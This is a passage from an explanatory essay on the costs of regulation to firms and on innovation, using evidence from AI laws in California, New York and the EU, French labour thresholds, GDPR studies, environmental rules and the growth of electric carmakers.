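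Complying with rules also takes staff time. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. The firm's real loss is whatever those staff would otherwise have produced, which for a good researcher could be worth much more than the salary. Lawyers can draft a disclosure, but testing a model for dangerous abilities takes people who understand the model. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect AI to take over much of this work, including running tests and compiling reports. They suggest writing "automatability triggers" into laws, so that a duty takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. But the danger may arrive before AI can do that work.

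Finally, some companies never start. Meyers and de Streel (2026) point out in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* that barriers to entry protect established firms and so weaken the competition that drives innovation. This loss is the hardest to count because researchers can't survey companies that were never founded.

### What a rule can save a developer

Developers can be sued even where there is no safety law, and a clear rule can reduce that risk. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, while uncertain liability paralyses companies. In an invented example, a developer estimates a 5 percent chance of a $100 million judgment, an expected loss of $5 million. If following a rule cuts that chance to 2 percent, the expected loss falls by $3 million, so the developer benefits on average even if compliance costs $2 million. The developer saves this money only if compliance helps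 in court. Meyers and de Streel similarly argue that regulators' guidance should protect firms that follow it, not become a second layer of mandatory rules.

The European Commission has long argued that regulation also builds trust in new technology. This is plausible for buyers such as hospitals, which have to answer for the software they use. But a careful developer can also earn trust by voluntarily hiring an outside auditor. A rule can add to that trust when customers can't tell careful sellers from careless ones, or when careless sellers damage the whole industry's reputation. Meyers and de Streel are cautious about the trust argument, noting that Europe's privacy law did not produce the thriving privacy technology industry lawmakers had hoped for.

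One rule can also replace many. In mobile telephony, for example, Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in network equipment after the EU mandated a single standard, GSM, while several standards competed in the United States. GSM made networks compatible, which a safety duty doesn't do, but any common rule lets a company prepare once for a larger market. The California Legislature's *SB 53* does a little of this by overriding city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

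New York then brought its RAISE Act closer to California's law, but the two still differ on some points. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and usually 15 days in California, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A company can satisfy both by always meeting the shorter deadline, so in this case the differing laws require it to report faster, but not to set up a second compliance department.

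### The same duty for a laboratory and a start-up

Let *F* be the fixed cost of a rule, *R* a firm's yearly revenue, and *v* the part of the cost that grows in proportion to revenue. The rule then takes this share of revenue:

(*F* + *vR*) / *R* = *F*/*R* + *v*

The first term, *F*/*R*, shrinks as a firm grows, while the second is the same for every firm. If a duty cost every developer $2 million a year, *F*/*R* would be about 0.003 percent for a laboratory earning $68 billion, too little to have much effect. For a start-up earning $5 million, it would be 40 percent, which could force the company to close.

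Frontier laws use size thresholds to avoid most of the problem. New York's heaviest duties now start at about the same thresholds as California's, $500 million in revenue and 10^26 operations. At that revenue, the $2 million duty comes to 0.4 percent of revenue, the highest *F*/*R* any firm under the full duties could face. The start-up would be exempt from those duties. New York's law entirely exempts companies that only build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

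A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold still has lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report. But *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the California bill, puts the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. Revenue is a misleading measure for such a company because it runs on investors' money. If it has raised $100 million, even the full $2 million would be 2 percent of its funds.

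The AI Act's high-risk duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so a five-person company that makes software for screening job applicants can be subject to them. This is one reason the dispute over the Act's cost has centred on small firms.

### The dispute over the AI Act's cost

Renda and colleagues, from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, produced the main estimate of compliance costs for the European Commission in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. They listed the tasks involved in meeting each of five requirements, assigned hours to them using the German government's standard tables, and checked the results with industry. For an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, the estimated total was €29,277 a year, or about 17 percent of the development cost. The largest items were accuracy and robustness (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764).

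Companies would do some of this work without a law, and they would get better at it with practice. The study cut its 2025 estimate by about 36 percent to account for both. Assuming that 10 percent of AI products would count as high-risk, it put the global industry's costs that year at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion, excluding certification. A firm without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for checking its own work, would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

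That July the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, published a far higher estimate. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. A small business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40 percent of its profits. According to ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), the total did not include deterred investment or founders who leave Europe, which the Center considered unquantifiable.

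CEPS objected to how the Center had used its figures. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the Center had apparently multiplied the 17 percent by all AI investment, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and that it had ignored what firms were already doing. If CEPS is right about the method, the study's own assumptions reduce the Center's figure for 2025 to about €0.7 billion (a tenth of €10.9 billion, less 36 percent). The €400,000 was probably the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance, which only a company starting from nothing would pay.

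Mueller defended including the quality system. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). When the Commission argued that firms had to make their products accurate and robust anyway, Mueller told Tech Monitor that this "undermines the need for the law in the first place". That objection has some merit. If nine firms in ten already do what a rule demands, the tenth accounts for its cost and most of its benefit, so a government that counts the cost from only one firm can't count the benefit from all ten.

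CEPS was right about the headline figure, since the Center had counted the cost of duties for every AI product when most products would not have those duties. The dispute over small firms is less one-sided. A manufacturer of medical devices will have a quality system, but a new company selling hiring software may well not, and €400,000 is a fair upper estimate of what that company would need to spend. Haataja and Bryson (2021) add in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission left some of the CEPS study's cost categories out of its own assessment, so the official figures differ from those of CEPS. The CEPS study excluded outside lawyers and consultants, which may be the main expense when a law is new and unclear.

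Publications still use the upper estimates, even after the argument over them. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites costs of up to 17 percent and up to €400,000. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of the Act at €3.3 billion a year, the top of the CEPS range. All of these figures are still forecasts because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They are also a poor guide to frontier models, which cost far more than €170,000 to develop and have separate duties that lawmakers added after 2021.

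### What California's and New York's laws cost

Neither state seems to have published an estimate of what its frontier law costs a developer. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated only the government's costs under a July draft of SB 53. The state's justice department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year.

The closest official estimate for developers comes from a federal rule proposed under President Biden, which would have required quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups called this far too low, and they may have been right. But official estimates err in both directions. Federal auditors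 who reviewed 200 of them found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart asked leading language models to read the June 2025 RAISE Act bill and estimate the work it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. This is weak evidence, because the models had no access to any developer's records. When Rinehart gave three of them the federal rule, their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Still, the RAISE Act's upper first-year estimate is useful for judging scale. At about $100 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California impact assessment, 2,810 hours cost roughly $280,000. That is less than 0.06 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and it would stay below 0.6 percent if the true number of hours were ten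 times higher.

The final laws probably require less new work than that bill did. Under SB 53, developers that already disclose the required information in the technical documents they publish with their models have met that part of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In a California State Senate press release, SB 53's sponsor presented it as turning voluntary commitments into law. New York also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its cost could rise.

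By contrast, AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions of all kinds, might have cost individual firms $2 million to $6 million over a decade. That estimate, from Rinehart (2025), *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, was also produced by language models. The bill's definitions were so broad that a state agency feared they could cover Excel workbooks. Ordinary businesses would have borne the cost, so the bill threatened AI adoption more than the capability of the best models.

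### French firms that stay below 50 employees

Compliance estimates don't measure whether a rule makes companies innovate less. The best evidence on that comes from French labour law. Once a French firm has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this sudden increase in requirements to study how regulation affects patenting.

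One study matched patents to tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms, most of them small. The share of firms that patent rises steadily with size until just below 50 employees, where it drops. Above 50 it rises again, but more slowly. The slowdown does not appear in American and British data, where no comparable regulatory burden begins at that size.

Firms just below the threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists ran a second test. They looked for firms whose export markets had grown through no effort of their own, such as a company that was already selling cars to China when Chinese demand surged. Among manufacturers that exported, a market 10 percent larger led to about 1.1 percent more patents on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. They seem to have passed up the chance to grow because growth would have taken them over the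 threshold.

Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these patterns. They concluded that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profit and reduce total innovation by about 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss comes from larger firms innovating less, not from there being fewer of them. The behaviour near the threshold appears in the data, but the estimate of the national loss depends on the model.

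The lost patents were all for incremental innovations. The rules did not reduce radical innovation, which the economists identified by later citations and the novelty of the patent's text. The likely reason is that a modest improvement might take a firm from 49 employees to 52, which brings the full burden of the rules for little growth, while a breakthrough takes it far beyond the threshold. But the economists also cite a study by Griffith and Macartney, who compared multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries and found that strict job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. This evidence is too mixed to assume that regulation spares breakthroughs in AI, where steady small improvements may matter just as much.

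The French results also raise the question of whether AI developers will limit their growth to stay under $500 million in revenue. For a firm at that threshold with a 20 percent profit margin, a duty costing $2 million would take 2 percent of profit, close to the French figure. But the French burden rises with profit, like a tax, while a fixed $2 million would fall to 0.2 percent of profit at $5 billion in revenue. A developer that expects to grow tenfold therefore has little reason to stay under the threshold.

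## What Europe's privacy law did to technology firms

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more closely than any other rule for the digital economy, and it provides the best evidence that such a rule burdens developers. Two months before the law took effect in May 2018, *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) predicted that it would hold back AI in Europe and put European firms at a disadvantage against competitors in North America and Asia. (The paper's publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, later produced the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act.) Most research since then has examined whether the law harmed firms, rather than whether European firms lost ground to foreign ones.

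### What the law requires

GDPR covers all data relating to a person, including online identifiers such as browser cookies. A company needs a legal ground to use such data. Consent is one of six grounds, and people have to give it by a clear act, such as ticking a box. They can also ask a company to show them the data it holds on them, correct it or delete it. Companies must collect no more data than they need, keep it secure and report breaches within 72 hours. The fine for a serious violation can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

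*Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2022), a review of the evidence, reports that a public tracker had listed 1,279 fines worth €2 billion by September 2022. Most were for €10,000 or less, but the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

In a review of the research, Johnson concludes that most studies found harm to firms, especially small ones and those that depend on data, but also describes problems that affect nearly all of these studies.

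Few firms were unaffected by GDPR, which makes it hard to find a comparison group for difference-in-differences studies. The law applies to a Canadian online shop that ships to France, and some international companies found it cheaper to apply their new procedures everywhere. This spread of EU rules through companies' worldwide practices is called the Brussels effect. Studies that compare European firms with American ones may therefore understate the harm. Comparisons within Europe help a little. Several studies found larger effects in countries where businesses considered regulators strict, such as Germany and Sweden, as one would expect if the law caused those effects.

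Enforcement was also uneven. Most firms surveyed said they were not yet compliant at the deadline, and regulators fined no websites or advertising suppliers over their tracking practices until the end of 2020. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers in May 2018, but that use returned to its old level within a few months. Estimates from 2018 therefore measure the effects of a law that many firms were not yet obeying, and full compliance might have cost more.

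The law also reduced the data that researchers rely on. Adobe's web analytics software recorded about 12 percent less activity on websites after GDPR, but some of this fall came from users who refused tracking and may have kept shopping as before. Goldberg and colleagues, whose study Johnson describes, could establish only that real page views and online sales to Europeans fell by at least about 0.5 percent. Treating the whole recorded fall as real could therefore overstate the loss more than twentyfold.

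### Money for start-ups

Investment deals can be counted without cookies, so they don't have this problem. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European technology ventures with American ones from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect, the weekly number of European deals fell 17.6 percent relative to American deals, and the average amount raised per deal fell 39.6 percent. Companies up to three years old seem to have been hurt most.

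Those figures cover only four months under the law, so some investors may have been waiting to see how it would work. But a later version of the study found a larger fall in deals, 26 percent, according to Johnson. The journal article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, reports much smaller effects between the law's passage in 2016 and the 2018 deadline. It also finds the largest effects among new, data-related and consumer-facing ventures. These companies are the most exposed to a privacy law, so an unrelated European slowdown is a less likely explanation.

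Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used data from 2014 to 2019 to separate investors by location. Relative to deals for US ventures, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. The estimated fall in the number of deals led by Europeans was also about 13 percent, but it was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a sizeable fall or no change.

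*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and says the pullback eased over time. But joint deals between American and European investors became about 37 percent more likely, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led.

If some of this money went to American start-ups instead, the comparison overstates how much investment Europe lost. But it does not overstate how far Europe fell behind, which is what matters for the competitiveness argument.

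### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most dramatic figures. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by about a third within a year. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. New apps then appeared at about half the earlier rate.

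The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so few people would have missed them. The apps that were never released matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, not much less than the 47 percent fall in new apps overall. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, and that the missing apps included many that people would have used.

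Using these results in an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimated that app users eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, assuming developers can't predict at all which apps will succeed. The loss fell to 17.5 percent when they assumed developers have some slight ability to predict success, as their data suggest.

People also gained some privacy, but its value is very uncertain. Janßen and colleagues estimate the larger loss at about $29 per user a year, though they have little confidence in the dollar figure. They value the reduction in intrusive apps at $1 to $11. In a survey that Johnson cites, Polish students were willing to pay €6.50 a month (€78 a year) for their rights under GDPR. The students were valuing the whole law and were not spending real money, so the two valuations are hard to compare, but they differ enough to support opposite conclusions about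 whether the law's benefits outweighed its losses.

#### Did Google remove them?

Google was also removing apps from its store at the time. Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *Response*, a critique from the University of Oxford, that this explains much of the fall. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and according to Kollnig and Binns it removed those that missed the deadline. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in late March 2018 and half a million by the end of April, before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its total hardly changed that spring. Its store lost about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, but it had been shrinking at a similar rate before the law.

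Kollnig and Binns have no count of the apps Google removed, so they can't say how much of the fall the removals caused. But their explanation fits two patterns that Janßen and colleagues present as signs of GDPR's effect. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter, and Google had announced a purge of apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. The apps that disappeared had also received few updates, and Google was removing outdated apps.

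The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because it was about as large in Apple's store. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But the number of new apps began to fall in both stores well before the deadline. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app boom may have been ending anyway. GDPR probably deterred many new apps, but the evidence that it removed a third of existing ones is much weaker.

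### Costs and innovation in other firms

Apps depend unusually heavily on personal data, but *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studied a wider range of firms, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after GDPR took effect, EU firms were storing 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and had cut their computing by 15 percent. Firms use data and computing together, so when data becomes more expensive, they use less of both.

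The economists inferred from these changes that GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 22 percent on average, and by less for larger firms. But data is a small part of what firms spend, so their variable production costs (those that rise with output) went up by about 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing. This still adds up to €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in those industries. The estimate leaves out any effect on innovation, so the long-run loss could be larger.

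Johnson summarises a study by Koski and Valmari, who used the accounts of nearly 267,000 firms to compare European profit margins with American ones. They found no statistically significant change in European margins overall, but a fall of 1.9 percent in data-intensive sectors such as banking and communications.

Johnson cites Blind and colleagues, who used an annual survey of German firms from 2011 to 2020. In the 2018 survey, 35 percent of firms said that data protection rules hampered their innovation, while fewer than 5 percent said the rules helped. Blind and colleagues also found that innovation became more incremental and less radical. The French labour rules had the opposite effect, with firms giving up incremental patents. One possible reason is that the French rules penalised a firm for growing slightly, whereas GDPR creates the most legal uncertainty for companies that want to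 do something new with data.

### A regulated market or a handicapped nation?

Like the AI Act, GDPR applies to American companies that sell to Europeans. So if the law makes a product more expensive to offer in Europe, European customers are worse off, but European companies don't necessarily fall behind. They may even gain customers if a foreign competitor leaves the European market because of the law.

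But the law covers a company based in the EU wherever its customers are, while it covers a company based elsewhere only for its dealings with people in the EU. Suppose compliance costs 2 percent of the sales it affects. A European app developer pays 2 percent of all its revenue. An American developer that earns 18 percent of its revenue in Europe, roughly Europe's share of spending in the Play Store, pays 0.36 percent. Both have the extra cost on sales in Europe, but only the European developer has it on sales in the United States. The difference disappears if the American developer applies the same procedures worldwide.

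Fines have the opposite effect. Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, a foreign company with few European users risks a large penalty over a small part of its business. Johnson reports that foreign websites with few European visitors reduced their use of outside suppliers more than websites that mainly served Europeans did.

In the app study, EU developers lost about the same share of their apps as foreign developers did. In the year after GDPR, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent for developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, depending on the country. Whether GDPR or Google was mainly responsible, these losses are evidence of harm to the app market, not of a particular disadvantage for European developers.

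The investment and cloud studies do show European firms losing ground, because they compare companies in Europe with companies in the United States, but the loss seems modest. American venture funds have raised roughly $800 billion more than European ones since 2013, and the $1.6 billion a year in missing American investment is small by comparison. The cloud study's estimates are small too, but Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals, the companies most likely to compete abroad. Neither study could have detected the loss of a single start-up that would have become a world leader.

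#### Did the American platforms gain?

Europe could also have lost ground if the law drove business to the largest American companies. Two research teams cited in Johnson's review found that the market for services that websites use, such as advertising and visitor statistics, became more concentrated just after the deadline. Websites that stopped sharing data with some companies tended to keep the big ones. The same thing happened around later events, including a French enforcement deadline in April 2021, which makes coincidence unlikely.

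Google is among the largest of these suppliers, so some of the business probably moved to American companies. But Johnson gives no market shares for individual platforms, and the number of suppliers per website soon recovered. Many of the smaller suppliers that lost business may also have been American. The increase in concentration therefore shows that large firms gained on small ones, but not how much American firms gained on European ones.

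#### The prediction about AI

Patent data provide the closest test of what Wallace and Castro predicted. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the methods needed. According to the VoxEU column *Redirecting AI* (2025), applicants with more exposure to European markets responded to GDPR by filing more patents for methods that use less data and fewer for methods that need a lot of it. Firms based in the EU drove the shift. The law also appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall and strengthened established firms.

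Tomić and Dragičević (2026) are more optimistic. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, they found no absolute fall in European patenting after GDPR. European data privacy patents fell relative to those of other countries, but the number of high-quality ones increased. They also found that the EU outperformed the United States in AI patents, though they link this to the AI Act and the public funding that came with it, not to GDPR.

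The two studies may not conflict, since patenting can keep growing and still grow more slowly than it would have without the law. Tomić and Dragičević also counted applications to the European Patent Office, where an American company might not file. The shift towards data-saving methods could have mattered more than the number of patents, because the language models that came to dominate AI need enormous amounts of data. However, a patent count can't show whether any European firm would have built a leading model under looser privacy rules.

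## Environmental rules and the claim that strict rules can help industry

Environmental rules have a much longer record than privacy law, and researchers can often compare similar factories under different rules. This field also produced the most optimistic reply to the competitiveness argument, that a strict rule can make an industry stronger.

### Two predictions

The pollution haven hypothesis predicts instead that strict environmental rules hurt industry. If two companies differ only in the rules they face, the one with stricter rules has higher costs and loses customers to the other. Companies then build new factories in the country with lax rules, the "haven". This is the competitiveness argument applied to steel and cement. Economists also use a milder version, the pollution haven effect, which holds only that stricter rules shift some trade and investment, even if wages and transport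 costs matter far more.

Michael Porter, an American business scholar, challenged the hypothesis in 1991. He argued that strict rules push firms to invent cleaner methods, which can also save energy and materials. A country that regulates early might also benefit because its firms would already have the technology when other countries adopted similar rules.

*A Review of the Empirical Literature Combining Economic and Environmental Performance Data* (Dechezleprêtre and Kruse, 2018) describes three forms of the Porter hypothesis. In the weak form, regulation leads firms to innovate, whether or not they profit from it. In the strong form, the gains from this innovation exceed the cost of the rule. In the narrow form, only flexible rules, which set a result and let firms choose how to reach it, encourage innovation.

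Suppose a limit on fumes costs a paint factory €100,000 a year, and its engineers respond by inventing a process that saves €60,000 a year in solvent. The weak form is true in this case but the strong form is false, because the factory is still €40,000 worse off. If the process saved €120,000, the strong form would be true too. And if the law had told the factory which filter to install, the engineers would have had little reason to look for a new process, as the narrow form predicts. (Meyers and de Streel use "narrow" differently, for the claim that rules change the direction of innovation without necessarily increasing it.)

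Economists were sceptical of the strong form at first, because a firm that could save €120,000 should not need a law to make it do so. Porter's supporters have since offered several explanations for why firms miss such savings. Managers may avoid changes that are good for the company but risky for themselves. Or the first firm to try a new technology may pay for mistakes that its competitors learn from, so every firm waits for another to go first. A rule that makes them all switch at once would then help them all. These explanations show that the strong form is possible, but not how often it is true.

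### What happened to regulated factories

The main review of the evidence is Dechezleprêtre and Sato's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). It found that countries that adopt ambitious environmental rules before others can suffer measurable short-run losses in trade, jobs and productivity. The losses fall mainly on a few industries that use a lot of energy, and they are small compared with the effects of transport costs, workers' skills and distance from customers.

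One reason is that most factories spend little on compliance. American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4 percent of their turnover on environmental rules in 2005, and even steelworks, paper mills and oil refineries spent only about 1 percent. Sato and Dechezleprêtre studied trade among 42 countries from 1996 to 2011, using energy prices as a proxy for the effect of a carbon tax. When the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10 percent, imports rose by 0.2 percent.

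The losses look larger in comparisons within a country. Under the American Clean Air Act, factories face much stricter rules in counties that fail federal air quality standards. Greenstone, List and Syverson used 1.2 million plant records from 1972 to 1993 to compare polluting factories in these counties with factories under weaker rules. The stricter rules reduced productivity, meaning output from the same labour, equipment and materials, by 4.8 percent, almost all of it in the first year. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's policy brief *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2014) puts the cost at about $21 billion a year, or 8.8 percent of average manufacturing profits.

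In a separate study, Greenstone estimated that the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs, or 3.4 percent of American manufacturing employment, relative to the others between 1972 and 1987. Some of those jobs may have moved to lenient counties, so the national loss was probably smaller. The estimate also doesn't show that the same jobs would have gone abroad, since moving a factory to another country is much harder than moving it to the next county.

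#### Why the effects look so small

Companies have warned for decades that environmental rules would drive them abroad, but researchers find little sign of this. Dechezleprêtre and Sato offer two explanations. Companies may exaggerate the danger to weaken the rules, or blame a rule when they move a factory for other reasons. Or governments may be lenient with the industries most likely to leave. The EU, for instance, gave manufacturers many of their carbon permits for free. If the second explanation is right, the evidence shows only that cautious rules drive few companies abroad, and stricter ones might drive out many more.

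Averages can also hide large effects. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2004), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, studied American trade from 1978 to 1992 and found that environmental costs had almost no effect on imports in the average industry. They then grouped industries by how easily they could move, based on transport costs, the cost of building a plant, and how much firms gain from being near each other. A 10 percent rise in environmental costs went with a rise in net imports of about 3.2 percent in industries that were easy to move by all three measures, compared with 0.4 percent in industries that were hard to move. Heavy polluters tend to be hard to move, so studies that look only at the average miss most of the effect.

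### Does the innovation repay its cost?

The evidence for the weak form is strong. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that the EU's carbon market increased low-carbon innovation among regulated companies by 30 percent relative to similar unregulated ones. (The 2014 brief gave an earlier estimate of 10 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.)

Some of this innovation may replace other work. In a study of about 3,000 firms in the car industry, higher fuel prices led to more inventions for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, but inventions for combustion engines fell by almost as much. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no such displacement under the carbon market.

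The strong form has much less support. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that studies tracing the effects of regulation through innovation to profit find that innovation recovers only part of a rule's cost. Oil refineries around Los Angeles were an exception. They lost productivity when the region tightened its air pollution rules, but within a few years they were more productive than refineries elsewhere in the United States. Porter also claimed that countries benefit from regulating first, but Dechezleprêtre and Sato knew of no study that had tested whether such an advantage lasts.

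Newer reviews have not changed this much. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, which covers 1,035 publications from 1993 to 2025, finds consistent support for the weak and narrow forms, while support for the strong form depends on the setting. *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025), which covers 84 highly cited studies, agrees about the weak form but finds that researchers rejected the strong and narrow forms much more often. The two reviews disagree about whether flexible rules are better at encouraging innovation. The number of studies that confirm a hypothesis is also little guide to how large the gains are.

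Even a rise in productivity can be misleading, because the average goes up when the weakest firms close, whether or not the survivors improve. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, found that a Chinese rule from the late 1990s raised productivity by 5 percent among regulated firms in less polluting industries and left it unchanged in dirtier ones. Part of the gain came from firms upgrading their equipment and processes, and part came from firms closing.

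The case for environmental rules doesn't depend on the strong form, because a rule can be well worth having even if it leaves the regulated industry worse off. In the 2014 brief, Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite an estimate that workers lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings because of changes to the Clean Air Act. Most estimates of the health benefits were about a hundred times larger. Supporters of a rule weaken their case if they promise that it will pay for itself.

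### When rules help an industry

Meyers and de Streel ask when regulation might help European companies innovate. Their paper, published in September 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, had support or input from Amazon, Booking.com, Microsoft and four regulators. The three companies would benefit if digital rules were lighter, and the paper criticizes many of those rules. But Meyers and de Streel also defend the aims of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that binds all three, and advise readers to be wary when large firms call for deregulation that smaller firms oppose.

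They argue that a rule can increase innovation when it corrects a specific market failure. One such failure is a powerful company blocking others' inventions, as telephone monopolies once did by controlling which devices customers could connect. Another occurs when two investments depend on each other: drivers won't buy electric cars without charging stations, and nobody wants to build charging stations before there are electric cars. Where the market has no such problem, compliance takes money and staff away from more productive work.

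The GSM mobile standard solved a problem of the second kind, because manufacturers no longer had to guess which technology would win. Nokia and Ericsson helped develop GSM during the 1980s, so the EU was requiring a technology that its own companies already understood. Regulators can't count on this, and if they set a standard too early, they may commit a whole industry to an inferior technology.

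Green technology is a more mixed success. Meyers and de Streel note that many people credit carbon pricing for Europe's early lead, and they argue that it worked because cleaner alternatives were already emerging. Without them, it would mostly have been a tax. But they also acknowledge that China now dominates many green technologies. Chinese companies won much of the market that European rules had helped create.

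#### The limits of the Brussels effect

EU officials have hoped that the Brussels effect would turn strict rules into an advantage for European industry. When companies apply EU rules worldwide, or other governments copy them, foreign companies take on some of the costs that European companies already have. This removes a disadvantage for European companies, but they gain an advantage only if they can meet the rules more cheaply than their rivals or do better when customers care about quality.

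That condition seems to hold in some older industries. European makers of medical and industrial equipment already had a reputation for safety, and the EU's CE marking strengthened it. Meyers and de Streel argue more tentatively that EU chemical rules helped European producers stand out from cheaper Chinese competitors, although compliance costs rose.

In digital industries, the EU has been better at exporting its rules than at building companies. GDPR influenced laws and business practices around the world, but the United States leads in privacy technology, and American companies are among those that benefit most from the Digital Markets Act. Meyers and de Streel attribute the American lead in privacy technology largely to investors who accept high risks and to labour laws that make it cheaper to abandon a failed project. Europe's privacy rules did not change its investors' appetite for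 risk or its labour laws. Few other countries have adopted anything like the AI Act, so European developers can't count on foreign rivals facing similar duties at home.

### Did emission rules create Tesla and BYD?

Electric cars are a popular example of strict rules creating national champions. California adopted a rule in 1990 that required large carmakers to sell a certain share of zero-emission cars. Companies that fell short could buy credits from companies that sold more than they had to. ICCT's *International Competitiveness and the Auto Industry* (2017), a briefing from a clean-transport research group, says that Tesla benefited from this rule and made substantial profits by selling credits.

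In 2020, its first profitable year, Tesla earned about $1.6 billion from selling credits under various governments' schemes, more than its profit of about $0.7 billion. But it sold these credits to other carmakers, some of them American, so the rules worked like a subsidy paid by its competitors. This is good evidence that a rule can help a particular firm, but weaker evidence that these rules helped the American car industry as a whole.

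Tesla also had direct public support. The US Department of Energy lent it $465 million in 2010, and American buyers of its early cars could claim a federal tax credit of up to $7,500.

BYD fits the story less well. It started as a battery maker in 1995 and sold its first plug-in hybrid in 2008, about ten years before China introduced a credit scheme like California's. China had also begun subsidising electric cars before that scheme, and it kept national subsidies for buyers until the end of 2022. Chinese emission standards may still have encouraged invention. UCLA Anderson Review's *Strict Emissions Rules in China Spur Automotive Innovations* describes a working paper that found the standards increased car-related patents. But that finding supports only the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, and BYD needed customers and battery factories as well as patents.

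Europe also limited car emissions, but no European company comparable to Tesla emerged. Meyers and de Streel complain that European carmakers seemed more interested in cheating on emissions tests than in meeting the limits. Emission rules probably helped create demand for electric cars, while subsidies and existing skill in batteries helped determine which companies met that demand. The rules and subsidies overlapped for so long that it is hard to say how much each contributed, but the word "created" overstates the role of the rules.

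### From factories to AI models

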